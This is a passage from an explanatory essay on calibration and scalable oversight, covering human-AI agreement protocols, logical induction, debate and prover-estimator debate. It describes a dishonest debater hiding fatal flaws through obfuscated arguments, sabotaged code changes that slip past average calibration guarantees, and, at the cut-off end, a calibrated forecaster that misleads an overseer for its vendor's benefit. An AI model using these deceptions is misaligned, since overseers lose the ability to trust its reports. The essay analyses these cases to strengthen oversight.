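Nalisnick and colleagues ask whether a team of a person and a model is calibrated when both members are, and their answers are mostly negative. They assume that each member is calibrated for some way of grouping cases, and that the person gives only a verdict, such as "safe", not a probability.

One option is to train a second model that combines the verdict with the first model's forecast. Even the best possible combination stays calibrated for the model's groups but, under mild conditions, not for the person's, because the verdict omits how confident the person is. An engineer says "safe" whether she thinks a change is 95% or 60% likely to be safe, and the combined forecast cannot recover the difference. In a simulation, the combined forecasts had an ECE of 0 on the model's groups, but 0.09 on the person's groups when the person and the model shared information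 and 0.14 when they didn't.

Another method, from Kerrigan and colleagues, updates the model's forecast with Bayes' rule, using the person's past error rates. It assumes that the person's and the model's errors are unrelated, so it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model correctly gives a change an 80% chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. An engineer who correctly classifies 80% of safe changes and 80% of unsafe ones then says "safe". The method multiplies the odds by 4 to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the engineer looked at the same information as the model, the right answer is still 80%.

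Improving the model can therefore make the team's forecasts worse. On images of everyday objects that both people and a classifier had labeled, the best calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined predictions. On images of skin lesions, the best calibrated version did produce the best combined predictions when the simulated "person" saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and so had different information from the classifier.

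The alternative is to delegate each case to either the person or the model. The forecasts then stay as calibrated as the person or model that made them, but the router, which assigns the cases, has to identify where each is better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated router is optimal only if its groups separate the cases that should go to the person from the rest. The more fine-grained the person's expertise, the more of it the router has to capture, and it may end up capturing enough to make the person unnecessary.

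If the person relies on information the router lacks, even the best router is less accurate than one with that information. Suppose an engineer is right about 95% of changes by authors she knows and 60% of changes by others, and there are equally many of each. The model is right about 80% of both kinds. Without data on whom she knows, the router compares the model's 80% with her average of 77.5% and always chooses the model. With that data, it would choose her for authors she knows and the model for the rest, and be right 87.5% of the time.

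Results are similar on tasks like those an AI overseer faces. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They chose tasks on which both people and models made mistakes. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model Sonnet 65.3%, but the committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions. A perfect router, which picks the correct source whenever either is right, would therefore have been right 78% of the time. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and human–model pairings, the best real routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

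Recalibrating the confidence scores lowered their ECE but did not necessarily make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is expected because calibration does not guarantee refinement, which a router needs.

AI assistance could even remove what people contributed. When raters saw the model's top three answers with reasons, committee accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause, but the result is worrying for an overseer whose main job is to catch the model's errors.

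### Agreement through conversation

All these methods use one judgment from each side, and combining the two by a fixed rule is risky even if both are calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that no nontrivial deterministic rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst of the calibrated forecasts it combines.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the person and the model exchange estimates. The model gives a forecast, the person replies with an estimate, the model revises its forecast, and so on until two consecutive estimates are within ε of each other. For one change, the successive estimates might be 10%, 95%, 35%, 68% and 65%. Both then learn the outcome and move on to the next case.

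The key condition is *conversation calibration*. For example, among all cases in which the model's last estimate was 40% and the person then said 20%, the event should happen 20% of the time. The same must hold for every pair of consecutive estimates, at every round, for both parties. Neither party has to be calibrated conditional on the whole conversation history, because that would create far too many groups of cases to check.

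If both parties meet this condition, they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The proof follows the squared error:

1. Take the cases in which one party said u and the other then says v. By conversation calibration, the event happens in a fraction v of them.
2. On these cases, the average squared error of saying u is v(1 − v) + (u − v)², and that of saying v is v(1 − v). The reply is therefore better by (u − v)².
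3. If the conversation continues, u and v differ by at least ε, so the squared error on these cases fell by at least ε² on average.
4. As long as more than a share δ of all cases remain unsettled, each round lowers the average squared error over all cases by at least ε²δ. Settled cases keep their last estimate.
5. The average squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

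For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds, more than any engineer will go through for one code change. This limit assumes a worst-case starting Brier score of 1. A model like forecaster B starts at 0.09, so the same argument gives about 90 rounds. If the overseer also accepts ε = δ = 0.2, the limit falls to about 11.

Perfect conversation calibration is also unrealistic. An algorithm can achieve an approximate version, but the limit then doubles to 2/(ε²δ) rounds and applies only after on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a billion cases, ignoring constants.

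Agreeing on an action is easier than agreeing on probabilities. The two parties can exchange recommended actions and stop when each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best, as a share of the payoff range. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example, because every further round of disagreement raises the average payoff by at least εδ. With three actions, the parties need to calibrate for only nine pairs of recommendations.

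Software can make any existing model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but nobody can do the same for the person, and people are not usually good at giving calibrated probabilities. If only the model meets the condition, each of its replies is still at least as accurate on average as the person's previous estimate, up to small errors, but the two may never agree. The method also assumes that both sides talk in good faith, and an adviser with its own aims might not.

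### Agreement between Bayesians

These results build on a theorem that Robert Aumann, who also introduced correlated equilibrium, proved in 1976. If two Bayesians start from the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the world has finitely many possible states, taking turns to announce estimates leads to agreement after finitely many rounds. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of rounds needed for approximate agreement does not depend on the number of states. With probability 1 − δ, the two agree to within ε after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages.

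That is essentially the bound for conversation calibration, but the assumptions are very different. A doctor and a neural network don't share a prior, and even if they did, neither could compute the required probabilities. Collina and colleagues replace the prior with conditions that one can check against a record of past conversations. They also show that Bayesians with a correct common prior satisfy those conditions, so the older theorem follows from the newer argument.

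Aaronson's guarantee assumes a common prior and applies to a single conversation about a single case. Without a common prior, the guarantee is weaker and covers only how often the parties agree over a long record of cases.

### Agreeing while losing all the information

Two parties can agree immediately even when their combined knowledge would have led to a better decision. Suppose a code change uses either an old or a new data format, and the server it runs on requires either the old or the new one. Both formats are equally likely in each case, the two cases are independent, and the change is safe exactly when the formats match. The AI knows only which format the change uses, and the engineer knows only which one the server requires. Both say 50%, both are perfectly conversation calibrated, and the conversation ends immediately. With the usual payoffs, the overseer rejects every change and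 earns nothing. Someone who knew both formats would earn 5 points per change on average by approving only the half that are safe.

Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, or "exclusive or". The condition that excludes it, a form of *weak learning*, requires that whenever a rule using both parties' information beats a constant forecast on a set of cases, some rule using only one party's information also beats the constant forecast, perhaps by less. The example fails this condition because the joint rule is perfect and the one-sided rules are useless. The condition holds when the joint rule adds a score from each party, because if the sum correlates with the outcome, at least one of the scores must too.

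*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that under this condition the agreed forecasts can match the best predictor in a chosen class of predictors that see everything. The parties need a stronger property than conversation calibration. Within any group of cases with the same pair of consecutive estimates, neither party should be able to reduce the squared error by replacing its estimate with a rule based on its own information. Once they agree, no rule based on one party's information improves on the agreed forecast within any group of cases that receive the same forecast. The weak learning condition then implies that no rule based on both parties' information improves on it much either.

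How close the two parties get to the best joint rule depends on w(γ), the gain that a rule using only one party's information can always achieve when a joint rule could gain γ. If the remaining swap regret per case is r, the excess squared error is at most 2w⁻¹(r). For example, if w(γ) = γ² and r = 0.0001, the limit is 0.02. Directly testing whether a one-sided rule can always gain w(γ) requires data that combine both parties' information, which the conversation was supposed to make unnecessary.

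### Hullman's criticisms and the replies

These methods partly answer Hullman's complaint about private information. They extend the comparison from rules that use only the forecast to rules that also use the overseer's confidence, or everything both parties know. But they learn from past cases, and Hullman points out that human experts are reassuring partly because they may notice when a model's assumptions no longer hold. An engineer who recognizes a new kind of attack has no past examples of it to use for recalibration.

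Her other objections concern individual decisions. A doctor accused of negligence has to defend a decision about one patient, and may need to show that nobody with the same information could have done better. A calibration record doesn't show that, because forecasters who pass the same tests can disagree about one patient. The agreement theorems don't show it either, because they don't cover a share δ of cases.

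Hullman also distinguishes good individual decisions from calibration achieved by "clever posthoc error accounting", as when an algorithm adds noise to its forecasts to stay calibrated against an adversary. Conversation calibration uses algorithms from the same family. A defender can reply that its corrections also lower the average squared error of the forecasts, up to small terms, so the forecasts become more accurate as well as better calibrated. This is a good reply for an overseer who cares about averages, but it does not help the doctor in court.

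The same doubts apply to other ways of expressing uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The paper finds it unclear how that guarantee relates to what decision makers want to achieve.

A reader of Hullman's post suggested a more direct test, which is to randomly assign decision makers to work with or without the model and compare the results. The reader cited a trial in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3. Hullman agreed that such rigorous evaluation is necessary.

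## 2016 to 2026: estimates for claims that nobody can check

The methods described so far all learn from cases whose outcomes are eventually observed, but for some claims the outcome is never observed. Suppose an AI gives a 95% chance that a change to the payment code computes the right total for every possible order. The claim is already true or false, and someone with the code and unlimited time could work out which. But there are too many possible orders to test, so the overseer will never find out. Since 2016, researchers have looked for guarantees that would make such an estimate useful.

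### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about provable mathematical statements. If one statement implies another, a coherent forecaster must give the second at least as high a probability as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the laws of arithmetic imply it, so a forecaster who is certain of those laws must also be certain of the digit, even without calculating it.

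In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker requirement based on betting. They imagined a market that sells shares in every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Prices change daily, and a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a public list.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem is on the list, gain 50 cents every day. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017)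 notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either one. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys one of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1. A logical inductor's prices must therefore become consistent with the logical relationships between statements.

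The one restriction on traders is that their orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise the market would have the same problem as a forecaster facing Dawid's adversary. Consider a statement that says its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always profit, because the statement is true in the first case and false in the second. If the trader's orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither, and the market can choose that price. Foster's forecaster avoided the problem by randomizing the last digit of the forecast, whereas the market avoids it because traders cannot react to the last digit of the price sharply enough to exploit it.

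The algorithm that sets the prices resembles the contest between a bettor and a forecaster in online multicalibration, but with an infinite list of bettors. Each day, it adds another efficient trader to a trading firm, which limits every trader's budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then finds prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and these prices prevent that.

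### Calibration without a deadline

A logical inductor can learn patterns long before anyone proves the individual statements. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For large enough n, the inductor will give nearly 100% probability to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take centuries. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the probability it gives to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

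The calibration guarantee is weaker than the ones for online forecasting. It applies to an endless, easily generated list of statements that can all be settled in principle. If infinitely many of them have prices between 79 and 81 cents on the day they come up, and the share of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit is between 79% and 81%. If the share has no limit, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it.

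Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the share of true statements never settles. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned its own very distant digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Anyone who cannot compute these digits should say 50% every time. But the latest block always contains more than 90% of the statements so far, so at the end of each block either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of them are true. The forecasts then look badly calibrated, although no efficient reasoner could have improved on them.

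Foster's method would stay calibrated on this sequence because it receives each outcome before making the next forecast and could adjust soon after a block began. Similarly, if an efficient program can work out the earlier answers before the market has to price the next statement, a logical inductor's average error tends to zero, even on cases that a critic selects using past prices. Only the weaker guarantee applies to claims that nobody can check in time.

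There is also no general way to compute how long a provable statement's price will take to approach $1. Suppose someone could compute, for every statement, a day by which its price must exceed 99 cents if it is provable, and similar deadlines for prices even closer to $1. They could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the price missed a deadline, no proof would exist. This search would always end, because the price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, so nobody can compute the deadlines. An overseer who saw a price of 95 cents therefore couldn't tell whether the market had run long enough for that price to be trusted. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

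### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

A logical inductor relies on whichever traders have done well so far, regardless of why they did well. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead want estimates that follow from stated reasons. A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. It would work like a proof checker, except that the arguments need not be proofs. For example, about one in a billion integers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a range of a trillion integers there should contain about 1,000 primes. It may be impossible in practice to prove even that the count is between 500 and 2,000.

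Their main example is the sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating the first digit gives 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

The estimate of 90 was off by 12, but the information available at the time gave no reason to expect an error in either direction. Christiano and colleagues propose as a general principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the next calculation is expected to raise the estimate to 91, the estimate should already be 91.

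This principle is difficult to turn into a useful definition. One version requires that when the estimator estimates its own later estimates, the answer equals its current estimate. But an estimator could pass by recognizing such questions and handling them as a special case. The condition also does little to constrain estimates for simple inputs, since even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

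The alternative is to test the estimator on a whole distribution of expressions. Write Y for the true value, f for the estimate and X for some quantity that is easy to compute. The estimator is accurate with respect to X if

the average of (Y − f) × X is 0.

This is multiaccuracy with general quantities in place of groups, and Christiano and colleagues take the term from that literature. An estimator satisfies the condition exactly when adding a multiple of X to its estimates cannot reduce the average squared error. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its errors correlate with a, and adding 2a would remove them.

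If two arguments lead to estimates X₁ and X₂, an estimator can combine them accurately with linear regression, but it needs the average of X₁ × X₂. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this average can be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. In their proof, the true value is a sum of exponentially many terms, each argument adds up some of them, and the average equals the number of terms that both arguments include. They choose the arguments so that each shared term corresponds to one solution. This difficulty remains as of October 2026, because the fast 3-SAT algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

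The theorem rules out only an efficient way to find the exact linear combination. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that more complicated exact combinations are no easier to find, and they give an efficient approximate method for arguments that do not overlap too much. Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, so it must be positive if all the entries are. Regression gives an estimator of the permanent that is accurate with respect to three simple quantities, but it sometimes gives negative estimates for matrices whose entries are all positive. A more natural estimator avoids this but isn't accurate. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy over a distribution is unlikely to be the right way to make the principle precise.

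### Obfuscated arguments

An overseer who cannot check a whole claim may still check one small part of the argument for it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed using debates between AI systems to find the part that matters. One system defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and its opponent picks the one that looks wrong. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge. For example, a dispute about a large code change might narrow to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of that library the company has installed. The human can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

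Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Factoring is a simple example. Quick tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and no publicly known method can find the factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. If it picks a range at random,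 the claim about that range is probably true, and the dishonest debater can divide the range into ten smaller ones. After six rounds of random choices, the chance that the honest debater has picked a range containing a factor every time is about one in a million.

The judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest and dishonest ones can look the same. In both cases, one debater says every step is very probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it isn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough for random checks to find its flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few.

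### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, and only gives probabilities. The system that makes the claim is the *prover*, and its opponent is the *estimator*. In the paper's July 2026 revision, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, for example by claiming that a code change is safe. The estimator gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own.
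2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims, whose answers determine the answer to the claim by a fixed rule.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer to the claim.
5. If the prover said "too low", it earns the drawn answer (1 or 0) minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
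6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
7. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

The rewards penalize an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent in a way the prover can predict. If the estimator first gives a claim 90% and its later probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, a prover that answered "too high" earns 0.2 times the stake on average, and one that answered "too low" loses the same amount.

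Suppose the dishonest prover claims that the large number is prime and gives its ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator runs a quick test and assigns the claim a probability of 0%. It treats exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns each a 90% probability of being true. Because one subclaim must be false, these estimates also imply 0% for the whole claim, and there is no contradiction to exploit.

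The prover must now pick a subclaim. It will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's 90% is off by only 1/q, or 10 percentage points. The prover can't exploit that error, because saying "too low" gains it 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses it 0.9 in the other case, which averages to zero. If the prover hides the flaw again by dividing the range into ten, the estimator gives each new subclaim 99%, and the likely error falls to 1/q², or 1 percentage point, even though the estimator never finds the factor.

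### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

In that example, the estimator could work out good probabilities from how the prover built the argument. The general proof uses a version of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests are the calculations that turn the prover's choices and the answers to the subclaims into rewards. If no test can distinguish the true answers from answers drawn according to the estimator's probabilities, the prover earns about as much with the random draws as it would with the true answers. The proof shows that with the true answers it would earn almost nothing beyond the first reward.

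Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator's probabilities by online gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly reduces an error in small steps. Like the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, theirs repeatedly searches for a test that distinguishes the true answers from the drawn ones and corrects the forecasts accordingly, but it adjusts the probabilities of all 2^q combinations of answers instead of a single forecast. It stops when every test's average result differs by less than δ between the two sets of answers.

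The number of steps is at most of order 2^q/δ², regardless of the number of tests. For ten subclaims (q = 10) and δ = 0.01, that is about 10 million steps, ignoring constants.

However, nobody can run this version of the algorithm, because finding such a test requires the true answers, and here there are no recorded outcomes to use instead. The argument proves that a reasonably small estimator with the right probabilities exists, but training would still have to find it.

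### Stable arguments

The estimator can also easily undervalue an honest argument by assigning a slightly low probability to every subclaim, because these small errors may add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

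Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority vote among 12 pieces of evidence, such as the results of 12 tests of a code change, and eight of them point to the right answer. The majority disappears only if at least two of these eight come out wrong. If each has at most a chance ε of coming out wrong, the expected number of errors among the eight is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε. The factor ρ is therefore 4, even if the errors tend to occur together. If the conclusion instead needed all 12 subclaims to be true, ρ would be 12, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 12% doubt about the conclusion.

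The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, which stops the estimator from hiding an error by spreading it out. Suppose ρ is 4 and an honest prover correctly claims that a change is safe, but the estimator gives a probability of 60%. The prover loses 0.4 times the first stake because of this error. To stay consistent, the estimator must give the subclaims probabilities that also imply 60%, so at least one of them must be off by 0.1 or more. The prover picks that subclaim. If the estimator now gives the correct probability, it loses 0.1 times a stake that is four times as high, which is as much as it would have lost by correcting the error earlier. If it gives another wrong probability, the same thing happens in the next round, until the human judge catches the error.

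The paper's two main results cover honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim, and let s = 1/ρ^(d+1) be the prover's initial reward for a match.

- **Completeness.** If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can earn at least s on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average earnings below s times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin η. This holds even if the arguments are unstable and the prover has hidden the flaws.

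A prover that is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most 0.8s + η, while an honest one can earn s. The prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all of them and it chooses its strategy expecting the estimator's best reply.

### What the guarantee costs

Most of the saving is in human effort. With 12 subclaims at each step and d = 5, a complete argument contains about 250,000 final claims, and the human judges only one of them in each debate. An honest opponent that picked subclaims at random would need on the order of 250,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to give a useful training signal.

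The bound on computing power is much less encouraging. The estimator's size is of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and each of its steps may involve running the prover. In the same example, s is 1/4,096. If η is 1% of s, the bound exceeds 10²⁴ steps per bit of the question. For fixed q and ρ, the bound grows only polynomially with the size of the full argument, so the estimator is efficient in theory. A trained estimator might need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't show that.

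The 2026 revision corrects an error in the 2025 version of the paper and changes the definition of stability. The original definition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones, so it left out errors that occur together. For example, suppose all 12 pieces of evidence are right, but the estimator assigns a 5% chance to all of them being wrong at once. Under these estimates, each piece is 95% likely to be right, and the majority is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.001% of the time. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim, so it covers both independent errors and errors that occur together.

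For some true claims, the prover knows no stable argument. In many mathematical proofs, for instance, the conclusion no longer follows if one step is false. An estimator can then defeat an honest prover by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest. The protocol's soundness doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments make it less useful but not less safe.

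If the prover uses majority votes to make an unstable argument stable, however, the pieces of evidence must be independent, and the protocol cannot check that they are. If one AI model wrote all 12 tests and misunderstood what the code should do, the tests could all pass because of that misunderstanding.

### Human judgement and experiments

A human still judges the last claim in the protocol, and the theorems define the right answer by such verdicts, so they do not protect against a judge who makes systematic mistakes. The theorems also concern averages. The reward from one debate is only loosely related to whether the prover was right, so an overseer could use many debates to train a prover but could not use a single debate to decide whether a particular code change is safe.

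Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments and leave tests with language models to future work. Earlier experiments in which language models both debated and judged gave some signs that debate improves judgements on standard datasets, but used other protocols. For new experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles and taking the estimator's probabilities from repeated samples or token probabilities. They also recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, because the soundness theorem assumes that the estimator has adapted to the prover.

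## 2020 to 2026: missing outcomes, changing conditions and forecasters with aims

Prover-estimator debate takes a human judge's verdict as the right answer. Many overseers do the same when they score an AI's forecasts, because a verdict is all they have. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 code changes a 90% chance of being safe, and a second model judges 900 of them safe. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated against the verdicts. But if the judge calls every safe change safe, along with half of the unsafe ones, only 800 are safe. With the usual payoffs, the overseer approves all 1,000 and earns nothing, while holding them for review would have earned 2,000 points.

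Multicalibrating to the judge's verdicts would only reproduce its errors in each group. A better remedy is to determine the true outcomes for a random sample and subtract the judge's average error from its overall pass rate. If engineers examine 200 changes and find that the judge passed 20 unsafe ones and failed no safe ones, the corrected estimate is 90% − 10% = 80%. If the judge has rated many thousands of changes, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 if the engineers use only their own 200 results.

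The overseer's decisions also cause missing outcomes. A rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it was safe. If the AI assigns a 50% chance of being safe to changes that are safe 95% of the time, the overseer rejects them all and never discovers the mistake. Forecasts that are too high are easier to catch, because the overseer approves those changes and some of them fail.

This kind of selection can distort the record even at a single forecast value. In an earlier example, the AI rated 200 changes at 90%, and the overseer knew that a rushed team had written 50 of them. If the overseer rejects those 50, the record contains only the other 150, of which 148 are safe. Changes rated 90% then appear to be safe about 99% of the time, although only 32 of the 50 rushed changes were safe.

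The overseer can repair the record by sending a random 5% of rejected changes to review and counting each reviewed change 20 times. For 10,000 rejected changes, this takes 500 reviews. If half of the rejected changes are safe, each review loses 1 point on average, so the overseer loses about 500 points and learns the share of safe changes to within about 4 percentage points.

### Rare disasters

A few very inaccurate forecasts hardly affect ECE. Suppose an AI rates 20 changes out of 100,000 as practically certain to be safe, and only 2 of the 20 are. Those forecasts are too high by 0.9 on average, but they add only 20 × 0.9 / 100,000 = 0.00018 to the ECE. With the usual payoffs, approving the 20 changes loses 700 points, which is small over such a long record.

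If each unsafe change instead destroys a customer database and loses the overseer 100,000 points, the overseer loses 1.8 million points from the same approvals. This is consistent with the theorem that limits the overseer's loss to twice the ECE, because the limit is a share of the payoff range. With a range of 100,010 points, the limit is 2 × 0.00018 × 100,010, or about 36 points per change and 3.6 million in total.

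A group for dangerous changes would help only if the overseer had a very large number of outcomes. At these stakes, approving is better than reviewing only if the chance of failure is below 6 in 100,000. If n independent changes have all proved safe, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate this low would take about 50,000 dangerous changes without a failure. The overseer can much more easily review every change that could affect the database, whatever the forecast. This requires recognizing these changes but not estimating a tiny probability.

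### Changing conditions

Batch guarantees require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Multicalibration partly removes this requirement. Suppose bots write 20% of changes and humans write the rest, and 70% of bots' changes and 95% of humans' changes are safe. A forecaster who says 90% for every change is then calibrated. If bots' share rises to 60%, only 80% of changes are safe, and an overseer who trusts the 90% forecast and approves everything earns nothing on average. A forecaster who is multicalibrated on the two groups says 70% for bots' changes and 95% for humans', and these forecasts remain calibrated after the shift. The overseer can then review the bots' changes, approve the humans' and earn 3.6 points per change.

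More generally, let w(x) be how many times more common a case with features x is in the new population than in the old one. Here w is 3 for bots and 0.5 for humans. The average error in the new population equals the old average of

w(x) × (y − p).

If w is a weighted combination of the groups and the weights are not too large, multiaccuracy keeps this average small, and multicalibration does the same within each level set. So the forecasts carry over to any population that the groups can describe by reweighting, as long as cases with the same features are as likely to be safe as before. Reweighting doesn't help if the developer replaces the bots' underlying model and the bots' changes become less safe.

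Online guarantees also cover that case, but they hold only on average over a whole record. Suppose an AI forecasts well on 99,000 changes, and an attacker then submits 1,000 sabotaged ones, all of which the AI rates at 90%. These add at most 900 to the cumulative calibration error, or 0.009 per change averaged over all 100,000. Hart's bound for a record of that length is about 0.022, so the guarantee permits this, even though the overseer approves all 1,000 sabotaged changes and loses 40,000 points.

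The overseer could ask for calibration within each week by treating weeks as groups. With 52 weeks, 100 forecast values and 100,000 changes, the bettor's guarantee limits the error multiplied by the group's share of the record to about 0.04. A week is only about 0.02 of the record, so the guarantee does not limit the error within a week. Restarting the forecaster every week works better, but for 2,000 changes a week, Hart's bound on the expected ECE is 0.08, which is still rather weak.

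### Forecasts that change what happens

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its previous version helped to produce. They proved that the model converges if outcomes don't react too strongly to forecasts and certain other conditions hold.

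For example, suppose engineers test highly rated changes less carefully, so that a change with a forecast probability p of being safe is actually safe with probability 1.2 − 0.5p. If the model forecasts 90%, the actual probability is 75%. After retraining, the model forecasts 75%, and the actual probability rises to 82.5%. After another round, it forecasts 82.5%, and the actual probability falls to 78.75%. The forecasts approach 80%, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. If the engineers reacted more than twice as strongly, each swing would be larger than the last.

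Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if it were given. Suppose the AI gives a change a 90% chance of being safe, a senior engineer then agrees to help finish it, and 90% of such changes are safe. If the AI instead gives the same kind of change a 65% chance, nobody helps, and 65% are safe. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and an overseer who follows either has no swap regret. But the overseer earns 5 points per change in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Swap regret doesn't measure this difference, because it compares actions using the outcomes that occurred under the forecast given.

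*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) defends methods that derive forecasts by correcting past mistakes instead of trying to foresee outcomes. For example, if a bettor's stakes change continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always find a value at which the bettor gains nothing from either outcome. This holds even if people see the forecast and react to it. That is a good reason to think influential forecasts can be accurate, but it doesn't help to choose between forecasts of 65% and 90% when both would be accurate.

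That choice has to rest on other grounds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to separate code that follows explicit, audited criteria. If no forecast would make itself true, the code can choose one that comes close.

### A calibrated forecaster that misleads

A forecaster that wants a particular decision can do more damage. Take the game studio from earlier, which gains 10 points from running a safe change, loses 10 from running an unsafe one, and approves at 50% or above. Of 100 changes, 30 are safe. The AI knows which ones, but its vendor wants as many approvals as possible. It makes these forecasts:

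| Forecast | Safe changes | Unsafe changes | Studio's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | Approve |
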